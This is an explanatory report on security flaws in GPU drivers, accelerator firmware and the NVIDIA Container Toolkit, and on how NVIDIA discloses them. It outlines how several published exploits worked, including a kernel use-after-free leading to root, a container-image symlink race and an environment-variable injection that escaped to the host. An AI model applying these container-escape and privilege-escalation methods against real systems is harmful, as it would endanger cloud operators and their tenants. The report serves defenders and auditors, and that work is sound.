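# Security risks of GPU drivers, accelerator firmware and custom AI chips, and how vendors disclose flaws

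## What accelerator drivers and firmware do, and why they have high privileges

An accelerator is a chip built for parallel arithmetic. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was first built to draw images and now does most of the work of training and running AI models. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and the neural processing units (NPUs) in phones and laptops do similar arithmetic but have different designs. All of these chips depend on an ordinary processor, the CPU, which runs the operating system and uses two kinds of vendor software to pass work to the accelerator. A kernel driver runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has full control of the machine. Firmware runs on small processors inside the accelerator. The vendor usually supplies it as a signed binary, which is machine code without its source, accompanied by a cryptographic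 signature that the chip verifies before running the code.

Drivers and firmware can both reach memory that ordinary programs cannot, so a mistake in either can lead to privilege escalation, in which someone gains more rights on a system than its owner gave them, up to full control (on Linux, the "root" account). GPU drivers are large enough to contain many such mistakes. *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments* (Metzger, Markettos and colleagues, 2025) puts one Linux GPU driver at more than three million lines of code. It also cites a Google count for 2023, in which GPU drivers accounted for four of the nine privilege-escalation flaws on Android that attackers exploited before a fix existed. Phones use different GPUs from servers, so the count does not measure the risk in a data centre, but it suggests that attackers find GPU drivers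 worth attacking.

### Kernel mode, device registers and DMA

The CPU separates the kernel from other software. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where they can access only the memory that the kernel has assigned to them. Code running in kernel mode can read and write all of the kernel's memory and run the instructions that control the hardware. A program enters kernel mode by making a system call, which suspends the program and starts kernel code at a fixed entry point.

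Linux has a catch-all system call, ioctl, for requests that only one kind of device understands. A program opens a device file such as /dev/nvidia0 and sends a request number with a block of parameters, and the driver interprets them. The program may be hostile, so the driver, which runs with kernel privileges, has to check every parameter.

The driver has high privileges because it operates the hardware. A GPU's control registers appear to the CPU as a range of memory addresses (memory-mapped I/O). Writing to one of these addresses changes a setting or starts an operation on the chip, so anyone with write access has that degree of control over the device.

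A device can use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write the host's memory without going through the CPU, which bypasses the CPU's access checks. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* page, which covers direct access to devices, calls DMA the greatest risk to overall system integrity. The usual remedy is the IOMMU, a hardware unit between devices and memory. It looks up each address a device requests in a table that the kernel maintains, and blocks requests for addresses that are not in the table.

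Some devices on one card, or behind one bridge, can exchange traffic that never reaches the IOMMU. Linux therefore treats such devices as a single group and allows the group only one owner, according to the same kernel documentation. Linux also has a mode that works without an IOMMU, under a setting with "unsafe" in its name. A more basic limit is that the kernel fills in the IOMMU's table, largely at the request of drivers, so the IOMMU can confine a misbehaving device but does little against an attacker who already runs code in the kernel.

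Programs on a GPU use virtual addresses, which the GPU page table maps to physical memory on the GPU's own board or in the host. Each process has its own mappings, which stop one program's GPU work from reading another program's data.

### The path of one job

Suppose a program on a shared server uses CUDA, NVIDIA's programming interface, to multiply two large matrices. The program calls a CUDA library, and NVIDIA's user-space driver turns the call into commands for the hardware. The library and this driver run in user mode with the program's own rights. An attacker who takes over the library gains what the program already had: its data, the model in its memory and its open connection to the GPU.

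The library can't check every request to the driver, because programs can bypass it. The security company Quarkslab, which described two flaws in NVIDIA's Linux driver in October 2025, noted that most of the driver's ioctls accept calls from unprivileged users. NVIDIA meant them for its own closed libraries, but programmers can use the header files in its published source to write programs that make the calls directly.

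The program makes most of its ioctls at the start, when it asks for memory and a channel for submitting work. It needs only permission to open the device file, which any legitimate GPU user has, and the driver handles its requests with kernel privileges. If the driver fails to check a request properly, an attacker with an ordinary account may be able to get into the kernel directly. In Quarkslab's case, one ioctl accepted a type of memory that belongs to no GPU and then followed that memory's GPU pointer, which was null. The resulting crash left a reference to freed memory in a structure that the whole driver shares. Quarkslab's engineers used this "use-after-free" to read and write kernel memory and give their own process root privileges.

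Schock (2026) reported in *NVIDIA-Linux-Treiber* on 7 December 2026 that NVIDIA's Linux driver checked permissions incorrectly (CVE-2026-65152). The flaw let an unprivileged user with access to the GPU's device files alter memory shared with the host that should have been read-only.

Next the kernel driver allocates the memory and writes the GPU page tables, which are among the most sensitive operations in the sequence. Metzger and colleagues point out that an attacker who controlled this code could map arbitrary memory into a GPU address space. An ordinary GPU program could then read or change that memory, which might hold another customer's model weights or the kernel's own data. An attacker inside the kernel also has more direct options. The paper includes a two-line sketch of a backdoor in which the code that handles an ioctl sets the calling process's user ID to zero, the ID of root.

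The driver must also move memory in the right order. On AMD's GPUs, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *User Mode Queues*, the driver halts a program's work before it moves that program's buffers. It then updates the page tables, clears the GPU's cache of old translations and lets the work resume. A driver that skipped one of these steps could leave the GPU writing to a page that now belonged to another program.

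With memory in place, the program submits its work, and here the kernel drops out of the path. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, traced the route on an NVIDIA A40:

1. The user-space driver writes its commands into a buffer called the pushbuffer, which sat in host memory on the test machine.
2. It adds an eight-byte entry, giving the address and length of those commands, to a ring buffer called the GPFIFO, and moves an index forward.
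3. It writes the channel's number to a "doorbell", a register on the GPU that signals new work.

The kernel driver has already mapped the doorbell into the program's address space, so the program's write goes straight to the chip without a system call. The mapping is the privileged step. User space requests a physical address, and the kernel driver must refuse any address the program should not have. A missing check could give an ordinary program access to registers meant only for the driver. The channel's saved state stays in a region that user space cannot access, and the program gets only a small window for advancing its index.

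Because of this design, a defender's monitoring tool that records system calls will capture the setup of a GPU program but very little of what the program does afterwards. To capture the commands, Yan and colleagues had to modify the kernel driver and set a hardware trap on the doorbell's address.

On the GPU, a hardware unit fetches the commands and passes them to the engines that compute and copy data. Firmware manages how programs share the GPU. AMD's scheduling firmware assigns programs' queues to a limited number of hardware slots by priority and time share. On recent NVIDIA chips, a processor called the GPU System Processor (GSP) initialises the GPU and manages its resources.

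Such firmware can have broad control over the chip. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, the microcontrollers inside NVIDIA GPUs can move data to and from the host's memory by DMA, and code at their highest privilege level "has access to pretty much everything on the chip". On Ampere, the 2020 generation, the GSP's everyday firmware runs one level lower. An attacker who controlled the most privileged code could read the data of every program on the GPU whatever the operating system did, and the IOMMU would be the main remaining barrier to host memory. Access-control mistakes in firmware can also help an attacker on the CPU side. One such mistake, recorded in the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2017-0352 Detail* (2017), exposed sensitive GPU control registers to the CPU and so allowed an escalation of privileges.

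Finally, the GPU moves the matrices. Yan and colleagues found that for host-to-GPU copies below 24 KiB, the driver puts the data in the command stream and the compute engine writes it to its destination. For larger copies, a separate copy engine receives the source and destination addresses and transfers the data by DMA. When the work is done, the GPU writes an agreed value to a memory address that the program checks. The kernel does not approve the copy engine's transfers as they happen. The GPU page tables and the IOMMU determine which memory the engine can access, so an earlier error in either can let it read or write memory that the program should never have reached.

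### Why unprivileged programs get so close to the hardware

A kernel check on every submission is hard to justify when vendors compete over microseconds, because each system call takes time and AI workloads can submit small pieces of work at a very high rate. According to the Linux kernel documentation, AMD lets programs write to hardware queues directly because skipping the ioctl reduces overhead and lets the GPU submit work to itself. NVIDIA has continued to reduce launch time even where the kernel is not involved. Yan and colleagues found that, on their test machine, the CPU took 209 microseconds to launch a prepared chain of 2,000 small GPU programs under CUDA 11.8 and 5.9 microseconds under CUDA 13.0, which rings the doorbell once instead of repeatedly.

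With direct submission, the kernel no longer has to parse every batch of commands, which removes some places for bugs. But the commands still come from an untrusted program, and the hardware and firmware must now handle them safely.

The kernel driver still has to perform a smaller set of checks correctly. For AMD's queues, it should validate the addresses and doorbell numbers that a program supplies when it creates a queue, then track the buffers so that the program cannot unmap them while the queue exists. The kernel also needs to know when a job has finished, and a malicious program might lie about this. AMD therefore uses a special command that writes an increasing counter to memory that the program's queue can read but cannot otherwise write.

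Metzger and colleagues measured how much isolation slows a GPU driver by moving the driver for an Arm Mali GPU out of the kernel and into an ordinary process. They kept the urgent interrupt handlers in small sandboxes in the kernel. They also moved the page-table code into a separate kernel component that the operating system's vendor would vet, because a compromised driver with access to the page tables could bypass the isolation. Computing benchmarks ran 7.9% slower on average and 48.2% slower in the worst case. A second version used CHERI, a processor extension that enforces the bounds of every pointer in hardware, and reduced the average slowdown to 6% and the worst to 36.6%.

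The average penalty is far lower than the reputation of such designs suggests. However, the test machine was an experimental Arm platform, not an AI server, and the penalty depended on how often a program submitted work. The worst-case penalty of a third or a half probably matters more than the average to a vendor whose customers notice a few per cent. Linux, Windows and macOS all keep low-level GPU drivers in the kernel.

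### The parts of NVIDIA's software

NVIDIA's stack is open source in the middle and proprietary at the top and bottom. The top layer consists of the CUDA libraries and the user-space driver, which hold most of the logic that turns a program's requests into hardware commands.

Below these libraries, NVIDIA ships five Linux kernel modules. The Quarkslab flaws were in nvidia.ko, the main module, and nvidia-uvm.ko, which manages memory that the CPU and GPU share. The modules come in proprietary and open versions, which share the same underlying source code and use identical libraries. NVIDIA first released the open version in May 2022 and since 2024 has recommended it for both consumer and server hardware. Publication let outsiders read code that runs with kernel privileges, though that does not necessarily make it safer. Both Quarkslab's work and the tracing by Yan and colleagues depended on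 this access.

The open modules depend on the GSP, which runs closed firmware, so readers of the published source cannot inspect all the code that runs the GPU. The modules work only on GPUs from the Turing generation of 2018 onwards, because NVIDIA introduced the GSP with that generation. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) met the problem of closed firmware in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which encrypts data moving between the CPU and GPU so that even the host's owner cannot read it. NVIDIA's public diagrams show the GSP and two security processors, but their precise functions are largely undocumented. The researchers had to infer those functions by intercepting driver traffic and comparing it with the wording of patents.

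The reconstruction by Gu and colleagues shows that the GSP, which runs the closed firmware, communicates only with the kernel driver, so an ordinary program's requests must go through that driver. In nouveau, the community-written Linux driver for the same GPUs, the driver and the GSP communicate through a command queue and a status queue, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver*. Gu and colleagues also found that both the kernel and the user-mode CUDA driver can reach SEC2, a security processor that can decrypt and verify data. On the Hopper and Blackwell generations, another processor verifies the GSP's first firmware before anything else on the GSP runs, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*.

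### Which boundaries a driver flaw can cross

Operators separate the users of a shared server in three main ways. The weakest is to run their programs as separate processes. The kernel keeps the processes' memory apart on the CPU, and GPU page tables do the same on the accelerator. A container gives a program its own view of files, users and network, but the program still uses the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a hypervisor, the software that divides one physical server among several virtual machines, runs between that kernel and the hardware.

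A serious flaw in the kernel driver defeats the first two together. Containers on one server share the host's kernel, including its GPU driver, so a flawed ioctl that lets a process become root on a workstation can also let a container take over the server. Removing the GPU's device files from a container would block this attack, but the container needs those files to use the GPU.

Some operators run the container inside a sandbox such as gVisor, an open-source project from Google that handles most system calls itself so that they never reach the host's kernel. According to gVisor's *GPU Support* page, however, the sandbox copies the parameters of a GPU ioctl and forwards the call to the NVIDIA driver on the host. It exposes only three kinds of NVIDIA device file and allows only the ioctls on a list that its developers compiled by running a large number of GPU workloads. This keeps flaws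 in rarely used functions out of reach, but an attacker can still reach flaws in the permitted ioctls, and gVisor doesn't check DMA buffers. Its developers acknowledge these limits and advise users to install NVIDIA's driver updates promptly, with or without the sandbox.

Virtual machines can limit the damage from a driver flaw, depending on how the operator shares the GPU. In pass-through mode, the hypervisor assigns a whole GPU to one virtual machine, and the only NVIDIA driver that touches it runs in that machine's own kernel. A driver flaw that would otherwise give an attacker control of the host then gives control only of the guest, which a cloud customer usually has already. To reach the host or another virtual machine, the attacker needs another weakness in the hypervisor, the IOMMU's separation of devices, or the GPU's firmware. Pass-through protects against driver flaws better than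 the other arrangements, but it is expensive because each customer occupies a full GPU.

NVIDIA's vGPU software avoids that expense by letting several virtual machines share one GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Software User Guide*, the driver in each guest accesses the GPU directly for operations where speed matters. For management operations, it calls the Virtual GPU Manager, which runs on the hypervisor's side of the boundary. Like a kernel driver serving processes, the manager interprets requests from untrusted guests and has rights over all of them.

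The manager has had several flaws. An August 2025 record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) describes a buffer overflow that a malicious guest could cause in the manager, possibly leading to code execution. Another flaw, from January 2026, could have let a guest escape and compromise the hypervisor, according to eSecurity Planet's *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms*. NVIDIA disclosed 114 flaws on 30 September 2026, and the most severe, rated 9.9 out of 10, was in the manager for Linux, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026).

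NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature can split some GPUs into separate instances. NVIDIA can also give each virtual machine its own virtual function on the device, so that the IOMMU can confine that machine's DMA. Neither hardware measure fixes bugs in how the manager handles a guest's requests.

The manager and the ordinary driver also share code, so one flaw can affect both. NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Software R550 for Ubuntu Release Notes* list a version of the manager based on the open kernel modules, starting with release 17.0. *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)*, from the South Korean security company AhnLab, lists a use-after-free flaw as affecting the ordinary Linux driver, the guest driver and the Virtual GPU Manager. This listing does not prove that an attacker can exploit the flaw from inside a guest, but a bug found in the public driver source is worth looking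 for on the hypervisor side too.

| How tenants share the hardware | What handles a tenant's GPU requests | What a driver flaw can give an attacker | What still protects the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containers | The host's kernel driver | Control of the host | Little beyond the kernel's own hardening |
| Containers in gVisor | The host's kernel driver, behind a filter | Control of the host, if the filter allows the flawed call | The filter, against flaws in other calls |
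| Whole GPU for one virtual machine | The driver in the guest | Control of the guest | Hypervisor and IOMMU |
| vGPU | The driver in the guest, and the manager on the host | Control of the guest, or of the host if the flaw is in the manager | Hypervisor and IOMMU, so long as the manager holds |

In December 2026, the South Korean provider NHN Cloud said that intruders had breached containers and a hypervisor through NVIDIA driver vulnerabilities, according to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026).

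### The vocabulary of disclosure

Numbers such as CVE-2026-24187 come from an international catalogue of software flaws run by MITRE, a US non-profit. Each CVE record is the public entry for one vulnerability and contains an identifier, a short description, the affected products and versions, and links to further information. MITRE leaves many entries to the vendors. NVIDIA assigns the numbers for flaws in its own products, and the descriptions tend to be brief. For example, MITRE's *CVE-2026-24200* lists the component (the virtual GPU manager), the type of error (use-after-free) and possible effects ranging from denial of service to code execution.

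A CVSS score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on properties such as whether the attacker needs an account on the machine and how far the damage can extend. Under CVSS version 3.1, a flaw that any local user can easily exploit to take over the system scores 7.8. The same flaw scores 8.8 if its effects spread to something under separate control, as when a guest virtual machine harms its host. This base score does not include how often attackers exploit the flaw, so a flaw rated 7.8 that is under active attack can deserve attention before one rated 9.9 that nobody has exploited.

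Vendors announce flaws in security bulletins, which list vulnerabilities and the affected and fixed versions. NVIDIA's September 2026 bulletin listed 114 flaws, 98 of them in the display driver, spread across the kernel-mode layer, the firmware and other parts, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026).

The finder of a flaw and the vendor usually correspond privately before the vendor publishes a bulletin. In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw to the vendor and both keep it quiet until an agreed date, normally once a fix exists. During this quiet period, called the embargo, the vendor may also inform selected partners. Quarkslab's published timeline shows how much of this is negotiation. Quarkslab reported the two flaws it had found to NVIDIA on 18 June 2025. Almost four weeks later, NVIDIA said it could not reproduce them, and in August it asked Quarkslab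 to keep them quiet until mid-January 2026. Quarkslab answered that 90 days was the norm, held to a date in September, and then granted 30 more days in exchange for details of the planned fix.

NVIDIA published its bulletin on 9 October, 113 days after the report, without telling Quarkslab beforehand, and credited nobody for one of the two flaws. Quarkslab published its full account, with a working demonstration, five days later. By then, any machine without the new driver was exposed to anyone who could follow the account. The patch gap is the time between when a fix exists and when it reaches the machines that need it.

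## Driver flaws found by auditing code

Quarkslab found its two flaws by hand, probing the parts of NVIDIA's Linux modules that allocate and manage memory. Other auditors use fuzzing, in which a program sends a driver many malformed or unexpected requests and checks for crashes, or static analysis, in which a tool searches code for suspect patterns without running it. These methods tend to catch different mistakes.

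### Two flaws in NVIDIA's Linux modules

The first flaw is a null-pointer dereference. A pointer holds a memory address, and programmers set it to null, usually address zero, when there is nothing to point to. Kernel code that follows a null pointer without checking it will crash. An ioctl in nvidia-uvm.ko accepted "deviceless" memory, which belongs to no GPU, and code further down in nvidia.ko followed that memory's null GPU pointer.

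Linux responds to such an error with an "oops", which kills the process that made the request and tries to carry on. By itself, the flaw therefore lets an ordinary user disrupt the driver. ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, listed null-pointer flaws in this driver with a severity of 5.5 out of 10 in a notice on the October 2025 update.

The second flaw, a use-after-free, makes the null-pointer crash more serious. When a kernel thread starts certain kinds of work, the driver adds a record to a tree that all threads share, and it removes the record when the work ends. The record sits on the thread's stack, scratch memory that the kernel reclaims when the thread dies. If the thread dies before the work ends, the driver never removes the record, so the tree keeps a pointer to memory that the kernel may since have reused. The null-pointer crash kills a thread during such work. Opening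 /dev/nvidia0 afterwards, which any GPU user may do, makes the driver walk the tree and use the stale pointer.

A stale pointer is useful to an attacker who can choose what replaces the freed data. Quarkslab steered the kernel's memory allocator until a buffer shared between the kernel and Quarkslab's process occupied the old stack's address. The process could then put false records in the tree and read the driver's changes to them. Those changes revealed kernel addresses, which Linux randomises to make attacks harder. The false records also caused the code that rebalances the tree to write a pointer to an address Quarkslab chose. With that one write, Quarkslab replaced the kernel's record of an open file with a forgery, which let its process call kernel functions and gain root privileges.

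The flaws also affected servers, but the exploit was not ready for use on them. The demonstration ran on a ThinkPad laptop with an NVIDIA T550 GPU, although it used the server version of the driver package. The shared buffer came from the laptop's webcam driver. Few data-centre servers have a webcam, so an attacker there would probably need another way to control the freed memory. Quarkslab also warned that the exploit depends on timing and would most likely fail on a machine under constant heavy load. The initial crash leaves locks in place that make most of the NVIDIA driver unusable, which other users of a busy AI server would quickly notice.

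NVIDIA acknowledged the June report on the day it arrived. In July it said it could not reproduce the flaws, and Quarkslab sent further instructions on 24 July and a smaller demonstration program on 28 July. By 14 August NVIDIA had a fix for the null pointer under review, and it pointed out that this fix would also make the second flaw unreachable. Quarkslab agreed to extend the publication deadline to 23 October. NVIDIA released its fixes on 9 October without first sending Quarkslab the bulletin text, although it had offered to in August.

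NVIDIA fixed the null pointer flaw by adding a check that skips the GPU-related steps when the memory has no GPU. It addressed the use-after-free with a new function that keeps the thread's record on the heap, where memory stays allocated until code explicitly releases it. However, Quarkslab saw the new function used only in the place it had reported. Other parts of the driver still kept their records on the stack, so a different crash at the wrong moment might leave the same kind of stale pointer, though Quarkslab did not test this.

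Operators can easily look up the wrong entry for the null-pointer flaw. Quarkslab labelled it CVE-2025-23300, but NVIDIA credits Robin Bastide of Quarkslab with CVE-2025-23330 in its acknowledgements. Both are null-pointer flaws in the Linux driver and have the same score. The October update covers both, so the confusion does little harm to anyone who installs it.

### A race condition reportedly used against Azure

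The October update also fixed CVE-2025-23282, a race condition in the Linux driver. In a race condition, the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first. For example, one thread may check that an object is still in use, and another may then free it before the first thread accesses it. An attacker can send both requests at once and repeat them until the timing is right. GPU drivers have many opportunities for race conditions because they serve several processes at the same time and the GPU changes shared data while they run.

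At the Hexacon security conference, Palmiotti and Lovejoy (2025), of IBM's X-Force Offensive Research team, presented a kernel exploit against NVIDIA's GPU drivers in *CUDA de Grâce*. According to the talk's abstract, the exploit let an attacker escape from a container and reach other tenants on shared serverless machines. According to an apparently AI-written review published alongside the abstract, the flaw was a race that led the driver to free the same memory twice (a double free), and the pair ran the exploit in a live Azure AI environment and took over the host.

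Neither text includes a CVE number, but the flaw is probably CVE-2025-23282, because NVIDIA credits Lovejoy and Palmiotti with that flaw and it is the only race condition among the October driver flaws that ADGM listed. The evidence for the Azure result is weaker than Quarkslab's, which includes a full technical account and working code. It is unclear whether "the host" was a physical server or a virtual machine that Azure used to run containers. Control of a physical server could expose every customer on it, whereas an attacker in a virtual machine would still have to get past the hypervisor.

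The race could also affect the hypervisor. *CVE-2025-23282 (GCVE-0-2025-23282)* (2025), an entry in a database run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, lists the Virtual GPU Manager among the affected products. ADGM scores the flaw 7.0, which is typical of a local takeover that is hard to carry out. According to Wiz, a cloud security company, Linux users on the driver's 570 branch, which Quarkslab tested, needed version 570.195.03 to be safe from the race.

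NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) for October also describes a flaw in the Virtual GPU Manager. A malicious guest virtual machine could make the manager use a pointer that it had not yet set to a valid address. NVIDIA credits three researchers at VU Amsterdam with finding the flaw.

### Flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit is a set of open-source programs that make GPUs available inside containers. When a user starts a container, the toolkit adds the GPU's device files and NVIDIA's libraries to the container's file system. It does this from the host, with root privileges, before the container's own restrictions take effect. The toolkit works on files from the container image, which an attacker may have built. A mistake in the toolkit can therefore expose the host even if the kernel driver has no flaws.

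Wiz found one such mistake, CVE-2024-0132, by reading the source. The toolkit looked in a directory of the container for CUDA compatibility libraries, resolved their paths so that none could lead outside the container, and later mounted the libraries one by one. An attacker could prepare an image in which mounting the first library turned the second path into a link to the top of the host's file system, which the toolkit then mounted inside the container. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error because the path's target changes after the program checks it and before the program uses it.

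The mount was read-only, but that does not stop a program from connecting to a Unix socket, a file through which local programs exchange messages. Wiz connected to the socket that controls Docker, the software that manages containers on many servers, and had Docker start a new container with full privileges. The flaw also let an attacker mount host files inside gVisor's sandbox, though the Docker step needed changes on some Linux distributions.

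In a cloud that runs customers' containers, any customer can supply an image. Wiz found that it could exploit several providers' systems and, in some cases, could have taken over a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that run containers together) shared by several customers. The conference talk *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025) covered a single Container Toolkit flaw and its effects at Azure, DigitalOcean and Replicate.

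NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete. Wiz reported the flaw on 1 September 2024, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia Container Toolkit found to have worrying security flaws*, and NVIDIA published a bulletin and a fixed version, 1.16.2, on 26 September. Wiz initially withheld the details to give operators time to update. NVIDIA's security team then found a way to bypass the fix, which received a separate number, CVE-2025-23359. Operators who had installed 1.16.2 remained vulnerable until they updated to version 1.17.4, which fixed both problems.

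The security company Trend Micro drew wider attention to the problem in April 2025 with *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data*. The Hacker News (2025) identified the finding as CVE-2025-23359, which Wiz had already made public in February. Version 1.17.4 remained vulnerable only if an operator had switched on an optional feature that accepts compatibility libraries from the container.

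Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a simpler flaw, CVE-2025-23266, which its researchers reported through the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin on 17 May 2025. A container image can set environment variables, which are named settings that programs read when they start. One of the toolkit's helper programs inherited these variables from the image, even though it ran as root on the host. A standard Linux variable makes a program load an extra library as it starts, so an image could make the helper load the attacker's code. The build instructions for the image took three lines. NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July, 59 days after the report, and Wiz published the technical details two days later.

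Both flaws arose in code that handles CUDA compatibility libraries. Systems that used the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard way for containers to request hardware, avoided CVE-2024-0132 because CDI bypasses the faulty code. However, toolkit versions before 1.17.5 were vulnerable to CVE-2025-23266 only in CDI mode. An operator who switched to CDI to avoid the first flaw but kept one of those versions was therefore exposed to the second.

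| Flaw | Access an attacker needs | What the finders achieved | Severity score | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23280, with a null-pointer flaw as trigger | An ordinary account with GPU access | Root on a laptop | 7.0 (trigger: 5.5) | Driver update of 9 October 2025 |
| CVE-2025-23282 | Code running in a container with GPU access | Control of a host on Azure, reportedly | 7.0 | Driver update of 9 October 2025 |
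| CVE-2024-0132 and its bypass, CVE-2025-23359 | Control of a container image | Control of the host | 9.0 for each | Toolkit 1.16.2 on 26 September 2024 (incomplete), then 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | Control of a container image | Root on the host | 9.0 | Toolkit 1.17.8, bulletin of 15 July 2025 |

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes another, more recent time-of-check to time-of-use race in the toolkit, which affected versions up to 1.19.0 and which NVIDIA fixed in 1.19.1. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-54722 · Nvidia · Container Toolkit+1* (2026) dates the flaw to 1 July 2026 and scores it 8.5. The recurrence is not very surprising, since the toolkit's purpose is to perform root operations on files that someone else controls. Wiz recommends that services with several customers put at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, around their containers.

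### Fuzzing the drivers

Random requests rarely get far into a GPU driver. A program must first open the device and create memory and other objects, then refer to them by the numbers, called handles, that the driver assigns. A request with an invented handle usually fails at the first check. Fuzzing on real hardware is also limited to as many parallel tests as there are GPUs available.

Jung, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Moneta*, avoided both problems by using real programs for the preparation. They ran graphics and computing jobs in a virtual machine with a physical GPU and saved copies of the whole machine while the jobs were running. They then restarted the copies on a server without a GPU, where software imitated the chip's responses. Each copy resumed with the driver in the middle of a real job and valid handles already in place, and the fuzzer started from there. The researchers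 ran 128 copies at a time, for 24 hours per driver.

They found five bugs in NVIDIA's driver, three in AMD's and two in the driver for Arm's Mali GPUs, and the vendors confirmed all ten. To rule out false alarms from the imitation hardware, the researchers triggered each bug again on a machine with a real GPU. The ten bugs received only five CVE numbers, partly because the two most serious NVIDIA bugs share one, so a count of CVE records can understate the number of separate bugs.

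Those two bugs began with an integer overflow. Computers store most whole numbers in a fixed number of bits, and a result too large to fit wraps around to a small one. A caller could supply an ioctl parameter that made the driver's calculation of a memory size wrap around. The driver then allocated a block that was too small and wrote past its end, overwriting the kernel data that came next with values the caller could partly control. NVIDIA rated the bugs as high severity and listed code execution and privilege escalation among the possible effects.

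The saved copies were essential here. One of the two bugs appeared from a state that a graphics program had reached after 339 system calls, and the other from a state 9,441 calls deep. In each case a single further ioctl was enough. Jung and colleagues also measured how many basic blocks, or stretches of code without a branch, the fuzzer reached:

| Driver | Blocks reached with saved copies | Blocks reached without them |
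|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 17,115 | 7,591 |
| AMD Radeon | 3,879 | 3,613 |
| Arm Mali | 1,748 | 1,518 |

The gain was large for NVIDIA and modest for the others. The researchers attribute the NVIDIA result to requests that contain many handles and memory addresses. These values change from run to run, so a simple replay of recorded calls sends the wrong ones.

Even with this fuzzer, the researchers had to write descriptions of each driver's ioctls by hand. They tested only requests from ordinary programs on Linux, not attacks that start from a compromised GPU. The GPUBreach attack, covered in University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*, reaches driver bugs this way, by first corrupting the GPU's memory.

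Some work described as GPU fuzzing tests software other than the driver. *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis, 2026) describes a fuzzer built at NVIDIA to find memory errors and races in programs that developers write in CUDA, so its results provide little information about the kernel driver beneath them.

GraphicsFuzz, an older project, tested how graphics drivers handle shaders, the small programs that GPUs run to draw images. It found bugs in every combination of GPU and driver that its developers tried, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), a retrospective. One bug let a malicious web page capture the contents of other browser tabs on a Samsung Galaxy S6, and another froze machines running NVIDIA's Linux driver (CVE-2017-6259). Google bought the company behind the tool in 2018 and used the tool to turn bugs into permanent tests. A driver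 must now pass these tests before its vendor can call it conformant with Vulkan, a widely used graphics interface. Unlike a one-off audit, the tests can catch old bugs that return.

None of these three projects tested the kernel driver of an NPU or a custom AI chip.

### Recurring errors and how auditors find them

Fuzzers are good at finding use-after-free errors and overflows because researchers can build the kernel with checks that report an invalid memory access as soon as it happens. Jung and colleagues used one such checker for memory errors and another for faulty arithmetic. They suggested adding a race detector, which their tests lacked. A race may occur only when two requests arrive within a tiny interval, so a fuzzer can run the faulty code many times without exposing the flaw.

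A single attack often involves several kinds of error. GCVE's record for CVE-2025-23281, which Microsoft's offensive research team reported, describes a race in NVIDIA's Windows driver that leads to a use-after-free. In Quarkslab's case a null pointer led to a use-after-free, and in *Moneta* an integer overflow led to an out-of-bounds write. A bulletin may describe only one of these steps. An operator who ignored Quarkslab's null-pointer flaw because it scored 5.5 would have left the trigger for the more serious flaw in place.

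A missing permission check is harder to find with a fuzzer, since nothing crashes. The driver carries out a valid request for a user who should not have been allowed to make it, and only someone who knows the intended rule can see the problem. A recent example is CVE-2026-24190, which affects NVIDIA's drivers for Windows and Linux. MITRE's record places it in the kernel-mode layer, where a user could gain improper access to GPU resources, and Cybersecurity Help's *Missing Authorization in NVIDIA Windows GPU Display Driver* (2026) classifies it as missing authorisation. NVIDIA credits two researchers at Seoul National University. The flaw became public on 19 May 2026, and the security company LevelBlue has since reverse-engineered that month's Windows patch. In December 2026, NVIDIA's Linux driver was found to contain a similar flaw, an incorrect permission check.

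Static analysis can help once researchers know which check is missing. *PhantomMap*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, found that Arm's Mali GPU drivers allocate and map memory in separate steps and fail to validate the physical addresses involved. The researchers then wrote a tool that searched two generations of driver design for every mapping path with this weakness, and found 15 ways to exploit it.

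The researchers built a working exploit for each of the 15, starting from memory flaws that already had CVE numbers. Each time, the missing validation let them turn a limited memory error into the ability to read and write physical memory. Mali GPUs are mainly found in phones, where attackers already exploit GPU drivers, but the seriousness of a small memory bug in a server driver also depends on the checks around it.

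### How many flaws remain, and whether attackers use them

Audits cannot answer either question. Quarkslab focused on memory management, and *Moneta* covered one interface on one operating system. *Moneta* reached 17,115 blocks in NVIDIA's driver, but the share of the driver this represents cannot be determined from that count alone. A block that was reached may also still contain a flaw, because a calculation can work for a million values and overflow on the next.

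One way to estimate how many bugs remain is to have several teams search the same code independently. If they keep finding the same bugs, few easy ones are probably left. Two of *Moneta*'s five CVE numbers cover bugs that vendors or other researchers found at about the same time. But five is far too few for an estimate, and researchers who read the same papers may well search in the same places.

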